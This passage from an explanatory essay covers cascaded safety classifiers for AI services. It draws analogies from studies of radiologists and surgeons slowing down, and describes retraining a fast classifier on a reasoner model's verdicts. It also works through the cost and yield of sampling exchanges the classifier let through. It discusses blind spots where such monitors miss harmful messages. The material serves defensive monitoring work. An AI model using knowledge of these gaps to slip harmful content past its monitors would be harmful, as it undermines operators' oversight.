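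Surprise seems to matter more in some kinds of work. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* found that radiologists slowed down mostly after unplanned events, and that none of the slowdowns were planned beforehand. Sometimes they slowed down because something they expected to see in the image was missing. A classifier trained only on labels has probably learned little about what an input should contain.

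Surgeons sometimes carry on automatically when the situation calls for more care. Moulton and colleagues call this "drifting" in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), which combined the interviews with 147 hours of observation in 29 operations. Drifting led to errors and near misses. The surgeons said that fatigue and confidence influenced whether they slowed down.

These studies describe the switch but don't measure how often surgeons miss it, and interviews can't reveal moments a surgeon never noticed. Surgeons have one advantage over a fast classifier because their mistakes may soon cause bleeding or another visible problem. A classifier that lets a harmful message through usually gets no such signal unless its developers arrange one.

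### Retraining on the reasoner's verdicts

A reasoner can provide that signal. Developers add its verdicts to the fast classifier's training data and retrain the classifier, which may then recognize similar cases by itself. Cunningham and colleagues trained Anthropic's probe in much the same way, but they used the probabilities that another classifier, built from Claude Sonnet 4, assigned to each exchange. Yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data worked about as well, and training on more than a quarter of the examples brought no improvement.

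However, the reasoner examines only what the classifier passes on, so retraining on the reasoner's verdicts mostly improves the classifier on cases it already flags. In the example of a million exchanges with a strict threshold, the 80 new harms that the classifier missed would never enter the training data.

An operator can close this gap by also sending the reasoner a random sample of the exchanges that the classifier let through. A 1% sample would contain about 9,900 exchanges and add nearly half to the cost of the strict cascade. On average, it would catch fewer than one (0.76) of the 80 missed new harms. If the service handles a million exchanges a day, that is about 23 a month. Even that few may be useful, since McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with only 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would run.

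Most of the reasoner's "harmful" verdicts on the sample would be wrong, though. Each day it would correctly flag two or three exchanges, including familiar harms the classifier missed, and wrongly flag about ten, because almost everything in the sample is harmless. Retraining on all of these verdicts could teach the classifier to repeat the reasoner's mistakes. A person could easily check a dozen cases a day, but Faulkner and colleagues note that privacy rules or contracts prevent staff at some services from reading what users write.
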